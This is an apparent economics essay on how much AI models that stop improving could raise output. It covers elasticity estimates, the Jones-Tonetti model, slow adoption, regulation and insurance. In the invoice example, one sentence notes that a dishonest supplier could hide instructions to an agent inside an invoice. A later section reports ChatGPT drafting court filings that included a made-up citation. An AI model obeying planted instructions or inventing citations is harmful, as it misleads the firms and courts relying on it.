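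Nobody knows σ precisely. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They argue that σ must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, because that elasticity also includes firms changing which tasks they automate when prices change. One review of many studies estimates this broader elasticity at about 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Korinek and colleagues use a σ of 0.5, which originally came from a comparison of three broad groups of occupations, and note that some estimates exceed 1. If σ were 1 or more, unlimited AI work would in principle make output unlimited, however small the share of tasks AI could do.

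### Jones's argument

Computers are a good test because they have already made some tasks almost free. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. As Clancy also noted, US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year through earlier waves of automation. Jones thinks AI could speed up this growth, but only after it removes the vast majority of the weak links.

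Computers' share of business income is consistent with a low σ. Jones and Tonetti report that it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms use far more computing than they did, but its price has fallen faster than their use has grown. The figures date from 2024, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI chips.

In a May 2026 talk, Jones estimated that infinite software would make the US just 2% richer, since software is about 2% of GDP. The gain equals software's share only when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. It would be 0.9% with σ = 0.3, and about 4% if σ is 0.5 and the programmers found equally useful work elsewhere. The estimate covers only tasks that software already does. If software were free, firms would also use it for some tasks that people do now, such as checking invoices against orders, and AI would then affect much more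 than 2% of the economy.

Jones and Tonetti also consider what would happen if AI did all cognitive work for free. They assume that such work earns half of all pay, or a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, output rises by a little under 20%. In their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they used σ = 0.5 and got 50%. According to the blog Conversable Economist, Jones's essay includes a calculation in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

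These low figures assume that displaced workers produce nothing. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were equally good at them, output would rise by a factor of 1.8 instead of 1.2 in the case with σ = 0.3, and 2.4 instead of 1.19 in the essay's case. Jones compares the economy to a chain of 20 links in which 17 have become infinitely strong. If each link accounts for a twentieth of costs and σ is 0.3, output rises by a factor of 2.3 if workers stay where they are and 15 if they move to the weak links. Workers can make that move more easily than steel can be shifted between the links of a real chain. For frozen models, the number of accountants who could become nurses or electricians may therefore matter as much as σ.

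Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In mid-2026 he took leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI developer, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. The versions of the model described below predate the move.

### A model based on past automation

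Jones and Tonetti's model describes how the weak links might disappear over time. People or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. At the moment a firm switches a task to machines, people and machines cost the same, so the switch saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines improve quickly and people hardly improve.

The two economists asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to list tasks that US industries needed both in 1950 and today, and to estimate how far each was automated at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Yet labour still earned 58% of income in 2023 for doing the remaining 19%. Weak links would produce this result, because tasks that remain scarce command high prices.

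Jones and Tonetti calculate from these figures that machines have improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people have at theirs. They also calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in TFP since then would not have happened. Frozen models would similarly take over no new tasks once firms had put them to use everywhere, and cheaper copies doing the same tasks would add less and less.

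The calculation depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to improve it.

To look ahead, they add research to the model. New ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. The strength of this feedback is roughly

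Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the proportion of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the assumed yearly improvement in people's own work and 3% is the current growth of output. If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes. With σ = 0.3 and the historical rate of automation, 1.7% a year, Φ is about 1. At the computer industry's rate of about 4%, it is about 2.

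If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person is 4% above its previous trend by 2040 in the May slides. In the March version of the paper, it is 13% above trend by 2060, and growth is still only 2.5% a year in 2075. Growth in the slow scenario looks the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people must always do 3% of them. It eventually explodes in the first case and falls to about 0.5% a year in the second.

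In the fast scenario, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the latest version, compared with nearly 10% in the March version. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. These dates are probably too early, even if machines do begin to improve that quickly, because the scenario assumes that growth was already above 4% a year when the simulation began. The US has not grown that fast for any length of time in the 2020s.

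### Can firms get around the bottlenecks?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert forecasters disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will improve. Jones's critics disagree with him partly about the economic effects and partly about the speed of improvement.

The blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fast scenario. It argues that σ will stop mattering once people are no longer the weak links, and predicts robots with roughly human abilities by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blog predicts that by about 2030 AI will be better than people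 at any of these tasks that growth requires. It also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much about the effect of general-purpose AI.

The last point is fair, but the case for 2030 is weak. It relies mainly on benchmarks such as METR's time horizons, which measure work on computers, and on the assumption that physical work will follow. The slow progress of self-driving cars is evidence against this. Jones notes that people still do most of the driving more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA race, a US government competition for driverless vehicles. The objection is also much weaker if models are frozen, because the blog's forecast partly relies on training robot software with much more data and computing power, which would make the models more capable. Better robot hardware would still help.

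*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) suggests several changes to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which a single stock of ideas improves every task according to a fixed pattern. In practice, removing a bottleneck is profitable, so firms and researchers would concentrate on it. They could do so with frozen AI models. For example, a builder might have machines make whole walls in a factory so that fewer bricklayers are needed on site, and AI instances could help redesign the walls.

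Jones and Tonetti's model does include this kind of redesign, as new ways of doing an old task. Farmers have prepared soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. The model leaves out any special effort directed at the worst bottlenecks. But such efforts have often produced little, even where the incentive was strong. US construction is no more productive than it was around 1970, although buildings have become very expensive. In car factories, which have used robots for decades, people still thread the wiring through the body by hand.

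Coey also proposes treating AI as a third kind of input, digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. This would describe a billion instances better than grouping them with tractors and office buildings. But adding digital workers doesn't help with a task that none of them can do, so this approach makes little difference when the models are frozen.

Another of Coey's suggestions is more convincing. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, but people often do tasks with AI's help. For example, an electrician could show an instance a fuse box through a phone camera and ask which circuit to test. Once AI work is plentiful, output rises in proportion to what people get done on the remaining tasks. If frozen models made people 10% more productive at those tasks, output would be 10% higher on top of the gain from free AI work, raising the factor from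 1.43 to 1.57.

Coey's other objections are about research. AI might improve itself, or help scientists combine old ideas and choose better experiments, which would make ideas easier to find than in the past. Self-improvement would require models that are no longer frozen. Frozen models could still help scientists, although laboratory work and other slow steps would limit research too. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building an economic model that includes them.

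### Work that is likely to stay with people

Physical work is the clearest limit. About 38% of US workers, including builders, drivers, cooks, cleaners and factory workers, have jobs that Korinek and colleagues treat as beyond AI's reach without robots. These jobs pay less than average, so their share of wages is smaller than 38%. But many professionals also work with their hands or face to face. Doctors, nurses, other health professionals and teachers make up roughly another 12% of workers, bringing the total to about half. Jones and Tonetti's assumption that cognitive tasks earn half of all pay is therefore reasonable, though it is not a measurement.

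Robots could eventually do much of this work, but firms would need millions of them. The 38% amounts to about 60 million people in the US. A robot that could do everything a worker does and ran day and night would match 4.2 full-time workers, so replacing all 60 million people would take about 14 million robots. Factories worldwide installed a little over half a million industrial robots in 2024, mostly arms that repeat a few movements in a fixed place.

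The need for human judgement and accountability is harder to measure. Someone has to decide which product to develop, and a client may want a named engineer to answer for a bridge. Even where AI does nearly all of a task, a person's approval can become the weak link. Suppose that with AI's help one person can get through k times as many of the tasks that AI can do, and that workers move to wherever they are most useful. Output then rises by the factor

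(1 − s + s × k^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

With σ = 0.5 and s = 0.3, free AI work that needs no checking raises output by a factor of 2.04. If a person has to spend six minutes checking what used to be an hour's work, k is 10 and the factor falls to 1.58. With 12 minutes, it falls to 1.44. A check that takes a tenth of the original time thus removes nearly half the gain, partly because firms want more of the work as it gets cheaper and so need more people to check it. Better tools for verifying AI's work could be worth more than additional instances.

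Tacit knowledge is another likely weak link. It is know-how that is hard to put into words, and Patel doubts that memory tools can capture it. Instances can help record some of it by interviewing staff and comparing their decisions, and sensors can pick up some of what people notice, such as the sound of a machine that needs repair. No statistics show how much of the economy depends on such knowledge.

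People may also prefer that other people provide some services, even when a machine could. Jones mentions art, music and sport. Many parents would probably feel the same about a kindergarten teacher, though perhaps not about a tax adviser. As other things become cheap, people can afford more of these services, and the cost of providing them rises along with wages elsewhere, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. This would give the slowest-growing activities a larger share of spending, and so more influence on the growth of the whole economy.

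Land, energy and raw materials could hold back output even if machines did all the work. Jones's current model includes only human weak links, but in the podcast he named land and natural resources as other possible weak links. Bayesian Investor also expects energy limits to slow growth after 2030.

People who do the remaining tasks can benefit from being a weak link. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans and faster reading makes the rest of their work more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a self-driving car can take over their whole job.

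## Why might firms take years to put capable AI to use?

Even when instances can do a task, a firm usually has to connect them to its software, rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff before it benefits. Factories began replacing steam engines with electric motors in the 1890s, but productivity in US manufacturing didn't rise sharply until the 1920s. Some researchers expect AI to spread at a similar pace. Others think firms would adopt AI quickly if it could work like a person, so they see slow adoption as a sign that it can't. The disagreement matters for frozen models because firms can reorganise over time, but the models won't improve.

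### Methods, applications and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will bring change slowly. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects. They distinguish AI methods, such as large language models, from applications, the products developers build with those methods, and from adoption, when people and firms start using the products and change how they work. Each has its own speed limit, and most of the economic effect comes only with adoption. A developer can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but a hospital needs much longer to change how its wards work.

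Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, discusses their reasons. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations wait for a track record, and tests before release can mislead them. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Another reason is that much of a firm's knowledge is not written down. Developers also learn from real use, so they have to wait for people to try each version before they can improve it.

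In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if it keeps improving rapidly. They therefore thought that some readers had come to agree with them for the wrong reason, which was disappointment with GPT-5. They argued that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the easy parts of work, so AI often speeds up steps that were not causing the delay. Some of the hardest changes also require many organisations to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the problems this causes.

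Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in a 2025 footnote that self-improving AI would make them more likely to be wrong, and in 2026 they gave this exception more weight. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He still doubts that self-improving AI would quickly put people out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement, among other things. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI is put to use.

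Frozen models cannot improve themselves, so this exception does not apply to them. In the July lecture, Narayanan argued that firms and governments would gradually remove the barriers, perhaps over a couple of decades, even if models stopped improving. He also described AI as transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He and people who expect rapid change therefore disagree mainly about how soon the transformation will come.

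### The electrification of factories

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran along the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Managers had to place machines within reach of the shafts, often in places that didn't suit the work. The shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole floor.

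Thomas Edison opened a generating station in New York in 1882. By about 1895, according to *Industry & Innovation*, some factories had replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so little changed. In the early 1900s, factories began to use several smaller motors, each driving a group of machines. Eventually each machine had its own motor, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

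To take full advantage of this, owners needed new wiring, new machines and often new buildings, since a factory without shafts could spread out over a single storey. They also needed electricians, and managers who knew how to organise such a plant. Many owners had steam-powered factories that still worked well, and scrapping them early made no financial sense.

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David compared the electrification of US factories with the spread of computers. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power in 1899 and about half by 1920. Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year in the 1910s and about 5% a year in the 1920s. David found that the growth in electric motors could account statistically for about half of this acceleration. Electrification took about 40 years from the opening of Edison's power station.

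AI could spread faster than earlier technologies did because firms already have computers and internet connections and do not need new buildings to use a model. Some support comes from the IMF (2025), which finds in its magazine that information technology raised productivity much sooner than steam did, and by more. But computers took a long time too. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth did not pick up until the late 1990s.

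### The productivity J-curve

One explanation for such delays is that a new technology needs complementary investment in data, software, training and reorganisation. Economic statistics count the hours staff spend on this work as an input but leave out much of the resulting output, such as better procedures. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises when the investment pays off. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

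Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. For three years, ten of them stop their usual work to prepare the firm for AI. Measured output falls from $10 million to $9 million a year, and measured productivity falls by 10%. In the fourth year, the ten return to their usual work and output rises to $11.5 million. The firm gave up $3 million of output and now gains $1.5 million a year, so it breaks even at the end of the fifth year.

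If a tenth of all firms start this process each year, productivity across the economy falls for three years, to 3% below its original level. It returns to that level in the fifth year and reaches the full 15% gain only in the thirteenth, even though the technology stays the same throughout. But measured productivity would also fall if firms were wasting their money, so a dip alone does not show that gains are on the way.

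Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, looked for a dip of this kind in data on US banks from 2018 to 2025. A bank counted as an adopter if its regulatory filings mentioned terms such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model". Kikuchi compared banks that first mentioned such terms in 2023 with an average of banks that never did, weighted to follow the adopters' earlier profits as closely as possible. Adoption appeared to reduce return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital, by 4.3 percentage points, a large fall given that the average return was 10.8%. The estimated fall was 5.2 points for smaller banks and 1.3 for larger ones, perhaps because larger banks can spread fixed costs more widely.

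This is weak evidence for the J-curve. The data cover 809 banks, but the estimate rests on 10 adopters and 36 other banks. A bank can mention ChatGPT without using it, and the list of terms also includes "digital transformation". Profit is also not the same as productivity. In early 2023, several US banks failed and rising interest rates hurt many others. Kikuchi's quarter-by-quarter results also show returns falling before banks adopted AI and rising once they did. Kikuchi attributes the earlier fall to the cost of preparing for AI, but for banks that adopted at the start of 2023, most of those quarters came before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

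The idea that complementary investment matters has better support. Kikuchi cites research by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt on earlier information technology, which found that firms that bought the technology and let more of their staff make decisions had productivity gains three to five times as large as those of firms that only bought it.

### One firm's invoices

A building-supplies distributor might receive 120,000 invoices a year and employ eight clerks to process them. The clerks check every invoice against the order and the delivery record, sort out any differences and prepare the payment. They cost $60,000 each, or $480,000 a year in total. An agent that used 200,000 tokens per invoice, at the $0.91 per million estimated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, would cost about 18 cents an invoice, or $22,000 a year.

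Before the firm can save anything, it has to pay for the changes in the table. The amounts are illustrative.

| Cost | What the firm has to do | One-off cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Bring together supplier records from three systems and remove duplicates | $80,000 |
| Old software | Build a connection to an accounting program that has none | $150,000 |
| Permissions | Decide what the agent may see, change and pay, and keep a log | $30,000 |
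| Checking | Run the agent alongside the clerks for three months and compare the results | $50,000 |
| Redesigned roles | Write new procedures and train the remaining clerks to handle exceptions | $50,000 |
| Staff resistance | Pay bonuses to clerks who stay until the system works | $20,000 |
| Total | | $380,000 |

Permissions for AI agents are hard to set. Firms usually don't let the same person change a supplier's bank details and approve a payment, because someone who could do both could easily steal. An agent that does the work of eight clerks could end up with all their powers. A dishonest supplier might also hide instructions to the agent in an invoice.

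The amount of checking depends on how the agent fails. Narayanan points out that an agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. If this firm's agent fails only on handwritten delivery notes, the firm can send those to a clerk, but if it fails at random, someone has to check every invoice. Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes consistency and whether the agent detects its own mistakes, rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

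The clerks know things that the agent needs, such as which supplier always bills for delivery separately, but they have little reason to share them if they expect to lose their jobs. Meta's employees objected to recording their work for similar reasons. If the firm dismisses the clerks too early, it loses the knowledge.

Suppose the project succeeds and the firm needs only three clerks. Each year it saves $300,000 in wages and spends $22,000 on the model, so it recovers its $380,000 about 16 months after the system starts working. If the model were free, the firm would recover the money in about 15 months. A billion instances competing for work could make the model almost free, but that would hardly affect the firm's decision.

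A small competitor with one clerk and 15,000 invoices would find it much harder to justify the project. If its one-off costs were half as high and it saved half of the clerk's time, it would need seven years to recover the money. Such a firm would do better to wait until its accounting software vendor builds an agent into the product.

### Is slow adoption a sign of missing ability?

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls explanations based on slow diffusion "cope" for the fact that models lack the abilities they would need to be widely valuable. He argues that an AI that could work like a person would be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee. It could read all the firm's messages and documents within minutes, and the firm could avoid the risk of a bad hire by copying an AI that had already proved itself. Patel also quotes the AI researcher Steven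 Byrnes, who observes that skilled immigrants find a place in the economy straight away, without waiting for firms to redesign themselves.

Patel again blames the lack of on-the-job learning. He describes a dinner where a biologist mentioned having to decide whether dots on microscope slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, and an AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. But the training would have to suit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the next small task would need its own training.

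The comparison with a new employee fits the distributor well. A ninth clerk could start work within days because the firm designed its process for people. An agent that used the accounting program's screens as reliably as a clerk would not need a $150,000 connection, and one that learned from the other clerks would need fewer written procedures. More capable agents would therefore cost less to integrate. But the firm would still have to decide what the agent may do and who is responsible for its mistakes, which it has already settled for human clerks. Patel's argument also has little bearing on gains that require a new way of working, since even a very good employee cannot reorganise a company from a junior job.

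Programming is a useful test because firms have adopted coding agents quickly and face few legal barriers. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which found that agents increased the amount of code eightfold but the number of releases rose by only 30%.

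Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code used to take about a third of the time. If that part became eight times as fast and nothing else changed, the total time would fall to 2/3 + 1/24, or 71% of what it was, and output would rise by 41%. The 30% increase is not far below this. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that deciding and delivering slow the work, and that people should keep control of both. Patel could reply that an AI with a good engineer's abilities would do those parts too. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole debate depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. That leaves out the possibility that firms will keep people in charge of work that AI could do.

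Other observations would separate the explanations better.

| Observation | If the models lack ability | If firms are slow to change |
|---|---|---|
| New firms with no old software use the same models as established firms | They gain little more than established firms | They gain much more |
| Firms keep using a model that does not improve | The gains level off within months | The gains keep growing for years |
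| A developer releases a better model | Use jumps even at firms that have changed nothing else | Use changes little at first |
| Firms abandon AI projects | The agents had the data and permissions they needed and still failed | The agents never got the data or permissions |

The experience of OpenAI's researchers provides some evidence for Patel's view. They have easy access to agents and strong reasons to use them, yet the agents still need help with more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. The agents' success rate also doubled in seven months, much faster than most organisations change.

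Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation also overlaps with Patel's more than either side suggests. Narayanan reports that reliability is the barrier people mention most often, and reliability is an ability that a good employee has and an unreliable agent lacks. Developers may be able to fix that by training better models, but training cannot merge a distributor's supplier records. Both explanations are probably partly right for the models of 2026. If those models were never improved, unreliability would limit their use permanently unless better products could make up for it, while old software and outdated procedures would matter less over time.

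### Could the instances do the integration work?

Electrification was slow partly because engineers and builders were scarce. AI models are the closest substitute people have for software engineers, and a billion instances would make that substitute abundant. The US has about 6 million firms with employees, so a tenth of the instances would give each firm more than 15.

Agents can already do much of the distributor's project fairly well, including reading the old accounting program's code, building the connection and finding duplicate supplier records. If they cut the cost of the data and software work by 80%, the total would fall from $380,000 to $196,000, and the distributor would recover it in less than nine months. The small competitor would recover its costs in 3.6 years instead of seven.

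Instances could also shorten the testing. If an agent makes no serious mistakes on n invoices, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the firm needs 30,000 invoices without a serious mistake. The distributor receives that many in three months, but its small competitor would need two years. If the firms have kept good records, instances could work through years of old invoices in a day. But they could not learn from those invoices how suppliers will react to the new system or what will go wrong at the first year-end audit.

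Other parts of the work need people because they involve authority or trust. A finance director has to give the agent access to the bank account and accept responsibility for what it does. If the purchasing and accounting departments both claim control of the supplier records, the agent can suggest a compromise but cannot impose one. Someone also has to persuade the clerks to explain what they know. AI developers have found that customers need this kind of help. OpenAI sends engineers to help companies such as the tractor maker John Deere, and farmers directly, fit its models into their work.

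Managers' attention may be the tightest limit. Suppose a firm has 40 processes like invoicing, and its managers can change five a year without disrupting the business. Changing them all will take eight years, even if AI instances do the technical work for each one overnight. The firm could move faster by letting more people make changes, but its systems might then not work together.

New firms could avoid much of this by designing their work around agents from the start. Second Thoughts suggests that startups, or companies willing to ignore rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, might outcompete more cautious ones. A new distributor could run its invoicing with agents and one or two clerks from its first day. It would still have to find warehouses and drivers and persuade builders to change suppliers, so it might take years to win much of the market. New firms would probably gain customers faster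 in businesses that operate entirely online, where they need little equipment and customers can switch in minutes.

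## How much do law, liability and safety failures restrict deployment?

Law and liability limit even new firms that build their work around AI agents. US licensing rules stop AI from prescribing medicine or representing a client in court without a licensed person. Some insurers no longer cover harm that AI causes, and planning rules limit how many homes and power lines anyone can build. Most office work faces few of these limits. But heavily regulated sectors produce roughly 40% of US output, and safety failures could restrict AI in every sector by keeping the strongest models off the market.

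### Work reserved for licensed people

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The company Doctronic runs the system, which covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford University's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy protections.

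*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in November a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. The state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the pilot in April because it thought renewing a prescription requires reassessing the patient. Utah has since authorised an AI system to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, but KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every one of those cases too.

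Early results do not settle whether doctors could safely stop checking the AI's recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctors therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about one in 15 of all cases. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, but the state has begun an independent review.

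For now, the need for a doctor's approval limits how many prescription renewals AI can handle. If a renewal takes a doctor five minutes and checking the AI's work takes one, each doctor can handle five times as many renewals with AI, however cheap or plentiful the instances are.

It is less clear how licensing rules apply to legal work. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes a case in federal court in Illinois. The insurer Nippon Life alleges that a woman who had settled a disability claim used ChatGPT to try to reopen it, and that the chatbot wrote more than 60 court filings for her, which included a made-up citation. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, among other things. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool that improves access to justice and cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of the accusations require.

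The law lets people represent themselves, and two studies that Kalish cites found apparently AI-generated text in more than 18% of filings by people who do. Licensing may therefore restrict companies that sell AI legal work more than people who use AI for their own cases. But those 60 filings also created work for Nippon Life's lawyers and the court. If a billion instances made lawsuits almost free to file, the number of cases judges can handle could become a limit.

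### Liability and insurance

A firm that uses AI may have to pay for the harm it causes, and insurers are becoming less willing to share that risk. Most US insurers base their general liability policies on standard wording from the company Verisk. In January 2026, Verisk introduced an optional clause that removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. By April, five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use this clause or a similar one, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

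A review of state filings found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-2026, though this count does not show how many firms have lost cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over claims. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found that state-regulated insurers offer no replacement for firms that lose cover.

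Insurers worry that many claims could arrive at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that inspects products on an assembly line. If someone sets it up badly, it may pass thousands of defective products before anyone notices. The same error could also occur at many firms at once if they use the same model.

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 through an AI error. Their expected total loss is $10 million a year, and if the errors are independent, the total will rarely exceed $13 million. If all the firms use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the total is zero in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. An insurer covering all the firms then needs access to about $1 billion. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, each firm has to pay about $8,000 a year on top of its expected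 loss of $1,000. With independent errors, the extra charge would be about $24.

Real errors would fall between these extremes, and insurers could limit their payouts. The problem may also be temporary. Lyons compares it with hacking. Insurers began to exclude hacking from standard policies about 20 years ago, then built a large market in separate cyber insurance. Frozen models would be easier to insure than improving ones, because last year's losses would still predict this year's well.

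### Laws aimed at AI

The European Union's AI Act places duties on businesses that use AI as well as on developers. The strictest apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. For these uses, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires a business to monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and give competent people the authority to oversee it. The business must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the authorities.

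The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a guide by the law firm White & Case. The delay gives businesses more time but doesn't much reduce their work. Most of the Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2026. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* describes a voluntary code under which businesses label deepfakes and some AI-written text.

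The economic cost will depend on how much checking regulators expect. If a recruiter spends three minutes on each application, reading 1,000 of them takes 50 hours. Checking a 5% sample of an AI system's decisions at the same pace would take 2.5 hours. Article 26 requires competent oversight but does not explicitly require a person to review every decision. Invoice processing is not on the high-risk list, so the building-supplies distributor could automate it without meeting these duties.

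US states have passed narrower laws. Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont ban AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July, Tanner reports. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, warned that technology companies might decide smaller states were "not worth it" if every state had its own rules.

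### Housing, energy and transport

Other rules would limit output even if AI work were free. In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado argued that computers and the internet had done little for productivity in housing, energy, transport and health because they did not remove the main obstacles there. Developers of solar farms and transmission lines in the US face years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. Land-use rules are the main cause of high housing costs in large cities. Dourado expected AI to transform the media, which face few such rules, but the media are only about 2% of the world economy.

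Suppose a new flat costs $600,000, of which $250,000 is for the land and permission to build on it, $300,000 is for construction, and $50,000 is for design, legal work and management. Free AI work would save at most about $50,000, or 8%, unless it also made construction cheaper. If the city allowed twice as many flats on the same land, each would cost $125,000 less, as long as the landowner didn't raise the price of the land.

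Energy rules also affect the number of instances. On late-2026 hardware, a billion frontier agents would need hundreds of gigawatts of electricity. Instances could help write permit applications for the new power stations, but they could also help local opponents write objections.

### How much of the economy is heavily regulated?

The table gives a rough estimate for the US, using rounded shares of GDP from recent national accounts. Which sectors count as heavily regulated is a matter of judgement.

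| Sector | Share of US GDP | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 8% | Licences, approval of drugs and devices |
| Finance and insurance | 7% | Licences, supervision, lending rules |
| Legal services | 1% | Licences |
| Construction | 4% | Planning permission, building codes |
| Transport and warehousing | 3% | Safety and staffing rules |
| Utilities, mining, oil and gas | 3% | Permits, price regulation |
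| Real estate | 14% | Land-use rules |
| Total | 40% | |

Adding schools and the rest of government would bring the total to more than half. But the table greatly overstates how much work the law keeps from AI. Most of the real-estate figure is rent, including the estimated value of living in one's own home, and involves little work. Hospitals and banks also have many tasks, such as billing and programming, that need no licence. About a fifth of US workers hold a government licence, and even they spend part of their time on work that doesn't require one.

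If the law reserves for people a third of the tasks that AI could otherwise do, the TFP gain in the task-by-task formula falls by a third, from 10.3% to 6.9% in the case where every exposed task is profitable. The loss is larger if the reserved tasks are weak links. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and workers free to move, unlimited AI work on tasks that make up 30% of costs raises output by a factor of 2.04. If AI may do only two thirds of those tasks, the factor is 1.56, so the law removes nearly half the gain.

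Dourado's four sectors make up about 32% of GDP in the table. If their output stayed the same while output everywhere else doubled, total output would be 1.5 times as large, again assuming an elasticity of 0.5. Even unlimited output elsewhere would make it only 3.1 times as large. Assuming no growth in the four sectors is extreme, since AI can help hospitals and builders within existing rules.

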